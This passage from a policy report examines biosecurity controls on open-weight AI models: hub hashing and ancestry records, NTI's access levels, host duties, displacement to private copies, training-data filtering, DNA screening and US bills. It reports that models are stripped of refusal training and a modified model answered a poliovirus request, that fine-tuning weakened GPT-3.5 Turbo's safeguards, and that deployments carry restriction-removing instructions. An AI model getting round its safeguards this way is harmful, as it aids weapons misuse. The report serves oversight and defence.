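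Hashes would work well against plain re-uploads. If hubs had shared the hashes of the models they removed, Hugging Face could have recognised any unchanged file from Civitai on upload. But a hub that blocked a file by its hash would still offer all the models derived from it, even if nobody was trying to evade the block. Further training changes the weights, compression rounds them off, merging averages two sets of them, and even saving the same weights in a different format produces a different file.

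Comparing weights would identify more derived models, because light further training usually leaves a model's weights close to its parent's. It would not help with distillation, which passes on a model's ability without its weights. DeepSeek, for example, made its distilled models by training other companies' open models on answers from its own larger model. Anyone applying a biology rule to them would need to know about both the model that supplied the starting weights and the one that supplied much of the ability.

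An ancestry record would list these connections. The survey of model cards calls the current lack of such records a "hidden heritage" problem. On its proposed safety card, developers would name the models they started from, any model whose outputs they used as training data, and any model that gave feedback during training. The survey also suggests making the record machine-readable, signing it cryptographically, and having hubs pass it on automatically when somebody uploads a modified version of a model.

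With such a record, a hub could respond to a finding about one model by restricting all its declared descendants the same day. It could also see when a derivative had extra training on biological data and so needed its own test. Hugging Face sells a service that trains models on its own machines, so for those models it knows the parent without relying on the uploader.

Some uploaders would leave out the parent model, carelessly or deliberately. A hub could reasonably hold back any large model with no stated parent until the uploader explained where it came from. Very few people can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most honest uploaders could answer in a sentence.

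### NTI's four levels

NTI published a detailed managed-access framework for deciding who may download which biological tools in January 2026, after interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity specialists. Its two principles are that access should depend on a tool's risk and that security should not shut out legitimate scientists, including those at poorer institutions.

| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
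|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad protein or genome model with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason |

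Developers set the level by assessing how much the tool could contribute to each misuse scenario on a list, which NTI adapted from the risk index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The level may rise if the developers used new experimental data, if the tool can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism. NTI would like biosecurity experts to take part but accepts that many developers don't have access to them.

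NTI says only level 1 tools should be released openly with code, training data and weights, because anyone with the full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and nobody can oversee its use. NTI's example of a level 2 tool seems to describe genome models such as Evo 2, whose weights anybody can download today, so the rule would have changed how some well-known academic tools were released.

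The last column shows that, from level 2 upwards, a tool behind an API is subject to the same looser conditions as a fully released tool one level lower. The host can watch for unusual numbers or patterns of queries, screen what users submit, and keep the safeguards in place. NTI adds that an API can widen access, because users need neither the hardware nor the skill to run the model themselves. Google DeepMind also sets looser conditions for API access to AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure model. Anyone can use a version of it through an API, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

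The checks on users become stricter with each level:

- At the lowest step, an email or phone check and some link to an institution or group with an interest in such tools.
- For users who must show a reason, a call or an identity document, plus evidence of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications.
- For users who must show a specific project, grant papers or evidence of institutional support, or a word with a colleague who knows the plans.

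Even the strictest of these criteria is less demanding than what DNA companies ask of customers whose orders resemble a dangerous pathogen, because a software tool produces only information. Interviewees warned that such criteria favour well-known universities and disadvantage researchers in the Global South, and one wanted a person, not an automatic check, to make the decision.

NTI's section on platforms comes closest to a host duty. NTI uses "platform" to mean both the computers that hold the tools and the organisation responsible for access to them. A platform could offer files for download, with separate rules for code, data and weights, or run the tools behind an API. It could also take over jobs that a university group does badly, such as checking users year after year while students come and go.

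NTI suggests two main kinds of platform. A funder or research network could run one for its own community, which would suit riskier tools because membership already provides a good deal of information about each user. An independent platform could host many lower-risk tools, with tutorials and comparisons to attract users. Interviewees expected both kinds to be expensive to build and maintain. They also raised problems of trust, since foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government, and some researchers might fear that a record of their interests would cost them funding.

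The framework is voluntary, and NTI leaves the choice of level to the developer. A host duty could require the hub to apply the framework's table, which would be a big change for a general hub. Hugging Face already lets developers gate a model behind registration and agreement to a licence, but gating is optional. *Know Your Scientist* proposes relying on universities to vet people, which would leave less for the hub to do. NTI's approach has the advantage of an API route for people who have no institution to vouch for them.

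Checking who downloads a model doesn't stop recipients from sharing it afterwards. Meta first released LLaMA only to approved researchers, but copies soon appeared on file-sharing networks. NTI therefore wants licences to restrict sharing. At level 2, recipients could share the tool only with other legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 they could not share it at all. For the riskiest tools, developers could let people work with the weights only on protected machines that prevent copying.

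Such limits conflict with the licences that many developers choose. In the survey of model cards, 61.4% of the 500 models had permissive open-source licences, which give everyone broad rights to use, change and redistribute the software. A developer who released a level 3 tool under one of them would have given up the right to object. The survey recommends licences written for open-weight models, with the use policy built in. It notes that breaches are hard to detect and expensive to pursue, so it also suggests that platforms could show badges for well-documented models and delist those repeatedly linked to misuse. Better cards would help honest users and evaluators, but they would not stop anyone from downloading a model.

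### Who should decide

In 2024 the US government asked whether hosting services should carry models that fail safety standards, and who should set those standards. Hugging Face replied that a model's use and usefulness depend on context, that it lets developers decide how widely to share their work, and that its content rules deal with specific harms such as breaches of consent. Elsewhere in the reply, it wrote that the US should make one organisation accountable for standards, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, was well placed to take this on. It also argued that evaluations were not yet mature enough to govern release, that no single measure, such as training compute, reveals what a model can do, and that governments should begin by asking developers to report voluntarily which repeatable tests they have run. Hugging Face concedes in its *Ethics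 and Society Newsletter #3* that openness comes with less control over risk.

Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, so it was unlikely to ask for the job of restricting them. Its points about evaluation are still fair, and biology is a good example of them. The same reply also leaves room for a narrow duty. Hugging Face wrote that models for a specific domain should follow that domain's own practices, and that an independent organisation could grant access to a gated model for particular research projects. Together, these suggestions come quite close to NTI's scheme.

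The strongest objection to making hubs judge models is that they lack the expertise. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023, and a larger hub would still have to hire biologists to assess a few models a year. Hubs' enforcement of their existing rules has also been inconsistent. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models for making pornographic images of celebrities that clearly broke the company's rules. A hazardous protein model would be far harder to recognise than those models, which had explicit file names.

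Hubs may have a stake in what they remove, as when GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took down exploit code for Microsoft's email server. Other businesses can also put pressure on them, as payment processors did with Civitai. A hub that faces penalties for leaving a dangerous model up, but none for removing a harmless one, will remove too much. Developers may also struggle to contest a removal. GitHub restored youtube-dl after receiving a legal analysis that most university groups could not pay for. And if each hub decides for itself, a model removed from one can be uploaded to another.

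Most of these objections weaken if someone other than the hub decides which models are dangerous. Özcan and colleagues observe that, without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Dozens of separate hub policies would repeat the problem. A government testing body such as CAISI, or an evaluator it approved, could examine the few models that triage selects and send every hub the same list with its reasons. The hubs would gate the listed models, find copies and declared descendants, and forward appeals, mostly with tools they already have.

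A fair process would also need a rule for models whose appeals are undecided. Gating them seems right, because a mistaken gate delays some researchers for a few weeks, but nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded. The evaluator should finish quickly, and the hub should gate new models derived from a listed parent model before their files go public.

One danger of a government list is that governments may want to put other things on it. In 2021 GitHub received a demand to take down software that imitated Xi Jinping's voice, on the grounds that it harmed China's national honour, and apparently declined to remove it worldwide. Unless the law limits the list to biological ability, with published criteria, a hub with users in every country could face similar demands from several governments at once.

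## Models run from downloaded weights with no host

Restricting or removing a model on a hub affects only people who have not downloaded it yet. Someone who already has the weights can keep using the model for years on an offline laptop or office server, without involving any company bound by a host duty.

### What disappears with the host

An inference provider keeps records, so investigators can find out after an incident what somebody asked and when. Someone who runs a model privately keeps records only by choice and has no account that a company could review, as Anthropic did in the chikungunya case. A private user with bad intentions also has no reason to install a misuse classifier.

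The most serious loss may be the ability to recall a faulty model. When a developer finds a fault in a closed model, it changes the copy on its own machines and every customer has the new version at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the old one still works. Testers may discover a dangerous ability months after release, for example when somebody first connects the model to a new biological design program. Hosts could then switch on a filter, but nobody could do so for private copies.

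A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but that training gives little protection. *The Open-Weight Problem* explains that refusal training teaches a model not to use certain knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. According to WYSU's radio report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), undoing the training used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become far easier. Many people don't need to do it themselves, because Hugging Face already carries thousands of versions whose makers have deliberately removed every safeguard, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports.

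In an essay for Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI, told a modified Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer was correct. Removing a model's refusals adds no knowledge, so a modified model can help an attacker only as far as its training allows.

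Closed models share some of this weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites researchers who weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But the developer of a closed model still receives every later request and can filter it, so the customer has weakened only one safeguard.

### How copies spread

A popular model soon exists in many versions. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models on its hub in 2025 and found that users increasingly make derivatives instead of only downloading originals. Alibaba's Qwen family is the largest source of derivatives. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report from August 2026, gives 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 180 to 210 new ones a day, or roughly 40,000 in the first seven months of the year. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026), perhaps because it counts other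 platforms too.

Most of these derivatives are harmless, and many are compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. They still matter for a recall because a compressed copy keeps most of the original model's ability.

Hubs outside the reach of a national law also distribute model weights. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, puts Qwen's downloads from Hugging Face at about 2.045 billion in 2026 and notes that this excludes other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, since an automated system may fetch the same file many times. If an American or European rule forced Hugging Face to restrict access to a Chinese model, ModelScope could still offer it to anyone.

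Even without a foreign hub, people can copy the files to another website, called a mirror, or share them peer to peer. In a peer-to-peer network, each person who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server for an authority to shut down. The leaked copies of Meta's LLaMA spread this way.

A model with 35 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits a second can download in under 25 minutes. A hub that restricts access to a model a week after its release will therefore be too late to stop determined people, though it could still make the model harder to find for those who hear about it a year later.

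### What people run on their own machines

The best public evidence on private use comes from *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, a security company's research group, working with Censys, a firm that scans the internet. They looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for using models on one's own hardware. Over 293 days they found 175,108 machines in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, and a stable core of about 23,000 machines accounted for roughly three quarters of the observations.

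These machines mostly ran small and fairly old models. The most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. About 72% of the copies used four-bit compression, which saves memory but reduces quality somewhat. Most of them would therefore have been well below the level of the models that the host duty described earlier would cover. But the scan took place largely in 2025, and owners can switch to a newer model just by downloading it.

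SentinelLABS also found at least 201 machines, about one in 870, with a standard instruction telling the model to drop its restrictions. The true number is certainly higher, because the scan could detect only instructions that the machines displayed to outsiders. A model whose weights somebody had already altered to remove its restrictions would not need such an instruction.

A larger gap in the scan is that it could find a computer running Ollama only if the owner had changed a setting, because by default Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. The count leaves out everyone who kept the default or used a different program. Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how many people run models privately.

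A private copy of a model may run on a cloud machine instead of a home computer. In the scan, about 32% of the machines were on the largest cloud companies' networks and another 32% were on telephone and home internet networks. A cloud company has its customers' billing details and can shut a machine down, so a duty on hosts would still have a small effect there, but a home network has no equivalent host. The scan could not classify the network type of 19% of the machines.

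SentinelLABS describes a "governance inversion" in which responsibility is spread over thousands of homes and server rooms, but nearly all of these sites depend on a few model families from a handful of laboratories. For biological misuse, this is a reason for developers to act before release, when a single decision still affects every later copy.

### How much open-model use passes through hosts

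OpenRouter, an API reseller, publishes the most detailed figures on hosted use. Its study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models had grown from as little as 1.2% of weekly traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks.

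The 2026 figures group models by country of origin. *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* (The Decoder, citing CNBC) says that Chinese models had more than 30% of traffic every week since 8 February, and as much as 46% in some weeks. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026), a commentary by a venture investor, puts their share at more than 60% by the summer, out of more than 20 trillion tokens a week, and at 58% of the tokens that American firms used in mid-July. Some Chinese models are closed, so these are not shares of open-weight use. But the leading Chinese families are mostly open, and open-weight models probably now account for at least half of OpenRouter's traffic.

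Price explains much of the change. Minevich reports that, according to OpenRouter's analysts, Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones, and a million input tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14. At that price, most people have no financial reason to buy their own hardware. Someone with one biological project could pay very little for all the model use it required, so a host is the easy choice for a misuser who isn't worried about being noticed.

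None of these figures shows what share of all open-model use goes through hosts, because a reseller sees only its own customers. Aubakirova and colleagues state that locally hosted models and companies' internal systems are outside their data. A rough comparison with the Ollama scan is possible if each machine writes 30 tokens a second without ever stopping:

- One machine: 30 × 604,800 seconds = about 18 million tokens a week.
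- The stable core of 23,000 machines: about 0.4 trillion a week, or 2% of OpenRouter's traffic.
- All 175,108 machines: about 3.2 trillion a week, or 16%.

Real machines are idle most of the time, although OpenRouter's total also counts the text customers send in, which a private machine reads much faster than it writes. OpenRouter is also only one reseller among many hosts. So the machines the scan found probably account for a small share of the total volume, though those it could not find might account for much more.

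Traffic volume is also a poor guide to misuse. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of open-model use was role-play and storytelling, and a biological project needs very little text by comparison. The risk depends on where the few people with bad intentions go, and traffic figures can't show that.

The study also shows that a reseller may know little about its own traffic. The researchers had no access to the text of requests. OpenRouter sorts about 0.25% of requests by subject, based on up to the first 1,000 characters. It does this only for customers who agreed to it in return for a discount. A duty to screen every biology request would be a large change for such a company, unless the inference provider behind it did the screening.

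### An estimate of coverage

The share of misuse attempts that host duties block is roughly

share of attempts using a host × share of those hosts that the law binds × detection rate.

Suppose that 70% of the people who seek a model's help with a weapon use a host, that the law binds 60% of the hosts they use, and that a bound host detects and blocks 90% of the attempts it receives. Bound hosts would then block about 38% of these people (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9). If half of those blocked switch to a private copy, the share stopped falls to about 19%. These inputs are invented because nobody has measured them, but changing them one at a time shows how much each affects the result.

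| Case | Uses a host | Hosts bound | Detected | Blocked | Still blocked if half switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Better classifier | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| More countries bind their hosts | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Novice who takes the easiest route | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Careful, well-informed user | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

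Extending the duties to more hosts helps much more than improving a classifier that already works well. A detection rate of 0.9 is optimistic for small hosts, which would currently have to rely on the weak open classifiers described earlier. The rate is for a whole attempt, which may involve hundreds of requests, so a filter that misses many of them can still catch the person if someone reviews the account.

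Multiplying the three numbers treats them as independent, and they probably aren't. A person who fears detection will look for a host that the law does not bind, so a rule that covers 60% of all traffic could cover far less of the traffic from people planning misuse. That is why the last row is so low. The formula averages two very different groups, and most of a host duty's effect would be on novices.

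The people who switch still leave a trace, because the host has already recorded their requests. It could report them if the exchanges were alarming enough, and it would have a name if it had checked their identity. They may also have to use a weaker model, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. In the first row, about 0.19 of all attempts stop and another 0.19 continue after leaving a trace.

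### Friction and displacement

In Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy calls a general ban on open-weight models a terrible idea and wants to outlaw only those that fail a safety assessment. He responds to the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes and that a ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He argues that governments still ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images, and that these bans do good without stopping everyone. In his view, an outlawed model would still be available in the same places as stolen credit cards, but ordinary users would stay away from it.

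The comparison with guns is limited because each gun has to be manufactured, while a model file costs almost nothing to copy. Copyright is a closer comparison, and piracy persists despite decades of enforcement. MacCarthy's stronger point is that inconvenience can be useful without stopping everyone. It best deters people with little skill or patience, who are also the people a chatbot helps most. Programs such as Ollama have weakened this argument by making a private model easy to set up, though the user still needs a suitable computer and a copy of a capable model.

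MacCarthy accepts that foreign hosts and customers are the real enforcement problem. He proposes that the United States require domestic and foreign models to meet its safety rules before they can enter the American market, and use this requirement as leverage for cooperation with China. But an older US government report from NTIA says that if other countries able to build such models don't restrict them too, the risks will remain whatever the United States does. In the formula, both arguments concern the share of hosts bound.

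*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access can make things worse. If people lose access and have no good alternative, they turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services or providers outside Western rules. Activity that someone could have audited then moves to places where hardly anyone can.

The evidence it offers is indirect. One example is smuggling in response to American export controls, including a network that moved at least $160 million in Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. But the US Justice Department broke up that network, and smuggling presumably made the chips more expensive and slower to obtain, which is the kind of friction MacCarthy wants. The other example is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools.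 Those were public tools, which normally run on a host's machines. The survey is good evidence that people ignore bans at work, but it provides little evidence about whether they move to private models.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack on the company's systems in July by a swarm of AI agents. Staff wanted a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, and first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the same sequence of events.

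This was hacking, not biology, but a virologist whose legitimate questions keep triggering a filter has the same reason to switch to a downloaded model. If many laboratories switched, hosts would see less of the legitimate work that helps them recognise what is unusual. Hugging Face also liked that stolen credentials in the attack records never left its own systems, and a laboratory would want the same for its unpublished results. The company recommends that defenders have a capable private model ready before an incident, but adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

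Access for verified users would probably have prevented that switch. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that combining restriction with governed alternatives, such as monitored cloud services with subsidised access, would keep a larger share of activity where someone can audit it. A host duty with a working route for legitimate biologists comes close to this combination, so the paper's objection applies mostly to filters without such a route.

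A rule could also limit displacement by applying only to a few models. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* sets out four types of intervention that the United States could use against open-weight models. Three would apply only if the government concluded that the models posed an unacceptable risk, for instance after standardised tests of dangerous abilities. Kim hopes that safeguards will improve enough to make all four unnecessary. Under these conditions, most users of open models would have no reason to avoid the rules. But the government would have to test models quickly, because six months after a model's release, people would long since have copied it.

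### Whether restricting release is worth its cost

Some people who take the biological danger seriously still doubt that opposing open releases is wise. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post written soon after the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, argues for this view. It estimates that open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Most of that comes from a small added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the post says killed about 30 million people. A 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the larger figure must depend on a higher chance, worse pandemics, or both.

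At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the post questions whether the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. It still concludes that such releases are probably good on balance, because open weights let outside researchers study how AI systems work and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The post argues that both effects should reduce the chance of AI systems escaping human control, a far larger danger in its view, which it puts at roughly 30%. It therefore advises people who share this worry not to campaign against the releases, but it does not advocate campaigning for them either.

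The argument depends on whether open weights reduce that larger danger, which the post admits is uncertain. A commenter replied that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with models of 8 or 32 billion parameters. If so, restricting only the largest and most capable models would hinder less research than the post assumes. The post's answer is also different for more powerful systems, such as those that could speed up research on new biological weapons.

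Host duties avoid much of this trade-off. A filter at an inference provider doesn't affect a researcher who downloads the weights, and a gate on a hub delays a verified researcher by perhaps a few days. The argument counts mainly against bans on release. It is partly out of date, because open-weight models have since reached the general level of Claude Opus 4, and some may already have the worrying abilities discussed in the post.

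### Safeguards in the model itself

One safeguard that still works without a host is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Deep Ignorance (2025), the experiment mentioned earlier, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. According to *The Open-Weight Problem*, the filtered models scored close to random guessing on tests of biological risk knowledge, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation. Even after further training on biological risk documents, they still scored well below models trained on unfiltered data.

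Filtering survives a download because it leaves no separate safeguard for the user to switch off. Its main weakness is that somebody can supply dangerous information in the conversation. A further technique helped with this, but nothing the researchers tested withstood supplied documents and further training together. The models were small by present standards, and the result may not carry over to much larger ones. One guess, in the post *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, is that filtering could cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

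Filtering training data takes little compute, but choosing what to remove takes expertise that a small developer may not have. A public filter, maintained by a government or a non-profit, would solve most of that problem. Few small developers would need it, because most start from somebody else's model and don't choose the original training data. Developers who build on an existing model would have only a light equivalent duty, which is not to add the missing material back before publishing a derivative. A small company that trains a mathematics or programming model from scratch would lose almost nothing by leaving out virology.

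Worst-case testing before release also works without a host. OpenAI's method of training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, described earlier, measures what a private user could eventually get out of the weights while the developer can still decide not to publish them. The test doesn't change the model, so it is useful only if someone acts on a bad result. The result also goes out of date as search tools and training methods improve, so developers should leave some margin for that.

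A staged release gives the developer more time to find problems. The developer first offers the model only through an API, watches how people use it for some months, and publishes the weights if nothing alarming happens. *The Open-Weight Paradox* includes staged deployment among the release norms that can filter out the most foreseeable harms. A small developer could have a commercial host run the model during the trial period, which would be a better use of hosts than asking them to act after the weights are published.

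Rules built into chips could in theory apply to private machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* favours chips that can prove how their owners use them, and suggests starting with three rules that record training runs above a set size, tie the most heavily trained models to approved machines, and make the hardware check in periodically. The first two depend on how much computation the training took, so they would miss a small biological model, and none of the three covers what a user asks the model. Existing chips would also stay in use for years without these features.

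### Pathogen data and DNA orders

Other controls apply to the data used to improve a model. The most useful data for improving a privately run model's abilities in biology may be laboratory measurements that only a few institutions produce. Biosecurity researchers have proposed a five-level scale that ranks biological data by how much they would add to a model's abilities, such as predicting which variants of a pandemic pathogen would spread more easily. Access to data at the top of the scale could then require the kind of checks that NTI proposes for biological tools. These checks would not restrict data that are already public, including the genomes of most known viruses. They would matter most for new experimental results and for biological AI tools.

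A biological design can't harm anyone until someone makes it. Many biologists order DNA from companies that manufacture it from a sequence the customer sends. A company that screens orders compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, checks who the customer is if there is a match, and refuses the order if the explanation is unsatisfactory. The screening is the same whether the customer used a hosted model, one run privately or a textbook. CSIS treats safeguards on AI models and oversight of DNA and RNA synthesis as the two critical choke points, and expects managing the risk to take several layers of defence.

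The forum post on open-weight releases rates screening even higher. It argues that with better software and serious customer checks, screening could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, though not from later systems that help experts invent new weapons. In the earlier formula, host duties blocked 0.19 of attempts after displacement. If DNA screening stopped half of the remaining 0.81, the two together would stop about 0.6 of attempts, compared with 0.5 for screening alone.

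Screening also has gaps. It can miss an AI design that works like a dangerous sequence but doesn't closely resemble it, as Microsoft's study examined. A supplier that does not screen leaves the same gap as a host outside the law. Some projects need no synthetic DNA at all. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* describes how Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to make a weapon from an existing strain of anthrax in 1993 and failed for lack of expertise. It also describes an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, that held thousands of vials, some possibly containing dangerous pathogens. The person who ran the laboratory also ran the Las Vegas house described earlier. The authorities had known of a possible second site since 2023 but found the house only after a separate tip.

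A US Senate bill, S. 3741, addresses DNA synthesis screening, as does a June 2026 letter from chief executives. A legal requirement would help for the same reason it would with inference providers, because a company that screens strictly on its own loses orders to one that does not. DNA suppliers are easier to regulate this way, since each order is a physical product shipped to an address, and a customer who is refused can't download a copy instead.

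## What present laws and bills ask of hosts

American legislators' frontier AI rules apply almost entirely to training, so a company that only runs or distributes other people's models has very few duties under them. European and Chinese regulators have more ways to impose duties on hosts, but few of their rules were written to address biology.

### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the same day. The bill covers a "foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including any further training by the developer. A genome model would fail both tests because it is not general-purpose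 and its training uses far fewer operations.

Duties increase with the developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Publish a safety report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual outside audit; registration |
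| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A hub does this with every file it offers, and an inference provider does it with every model it runs. But the bill requires "the frontier developer", the company that trained the model, to publish the report due before deployment. A hub could therefore deploy a frontier model without incurring any duty, and the full text places no standing duty on hosts.

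A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The official must set them at the level that best captures developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of better training methods. Those methods are why Kimi K2.5 can match Grok 4 while staying far below the threshold. The official might therefore conclude that the threshold should come down, but would have no power to lower it.

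The bill would affect hosts through its emergency powers. If a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict its deployment, including through particular "channels of access". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. An order would also bind anyone who has actual notice of it and "acts in concert or participation" with the developer in the restricted deployment. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

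A cloud company running the model under a contract with the developer would almost certainly count as acting in concert. A hub that kept the developer's own upload online after notice probably would too. An inference provider that downloaded the weights months earlier, under a licence that lets anyone use them, has no dealings with the developer. Courts interpret similar wording in the rule on injunctions as excluding people who act independently, so such a provider could argue that the order does not cover it.

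The orders extend to modified versions of the restricted model, including compressed and merged ones, and to models later trained in substantial part on its outputs. This is much broader than the hash matching that hubs use now. The orders would still not cover Kimi K2.5 or a small biological tool, because the model named in an order must be a frontier model.

### Room for state host duties

The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. States could still regulate "deployers or users", provided they put no substantive obligations on developers over training, evaluation or release.

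A state could probably still require an inference provider to run a biology filter. But the bill treats a company that trains or owns any AI model as a developer unless it is "solely a deployer", and many hosts train their own models. A state duty on such a host to report misuse could then count as forbidden incident reporting. A developer could also challenge a rule that made hubs hold back uploads until the developer supplied test results, because the rule would put pressure on the release itself.

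Trahan has since reworked the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws, widen incident reporting, and add audits for AI systems that help build new ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was still to come. None of the reported changes would give hosts a duty. But the new version would leave stricter state rules in force even where they affected developers, which would remove most of the difficulty just described.

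### State laws, Anthropic's draft and the voluntary review

Much of the federal wording comes from SB 53, which California enacted in 2025. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. On a plain reading, a company that downloads a model of that size and trains it a little further does not qualify, because it did not use that computation itself. A large developer that also hosts models has no extra duties as a host. Google, for example, would have no duties under SB 53 for running another company's open-weight model if that model were below the threshold.

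According to Mondaq, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, and California, New York and Illinois all use computation to define the models they cover. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went slightly further by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That would have addressed one way that small training runs produce capable models, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

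Anthropic has shared its draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would let the government halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only for a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A biological weapon is one of three permitted grounds. Anthropic's June framework limits the rules to the largest developers, so the draft would not cover hosts or small developers.

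| Instrument | Status | Who is bound | Trigger | Binds a company that only hosts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Frontier developers | A compute threshold | Apparently not |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A compute threshold and size | No |
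| Utah HB 286 | Failed in 2026 | Frontier developers | 10^26 operations | No |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | The largest developers | A very large model, plus revenue or research spending | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Nobody | Classified tests of hacking ability | No |

The last of these is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed in June 2026. Under it, developers may give agencies access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before release. It is the only instrument in the table triggered by ability rather than computation, but that ability is hacking, so a model could be excellent at virology and still not qualify. The order also bars its use to create mandatory licensing for developing or distributing models.

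Open-weight models seem to be exempt even from the White House framework for testing AI models. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told leading AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, adds that American open-weight models are reportedly exempt too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the government had still not published the framework in September, so outsiders cannot check the terms of the exemption. If the reports are right, the federal government has declined to test the models that developers control least after release.

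### American drafts and statutes closer to a host duty

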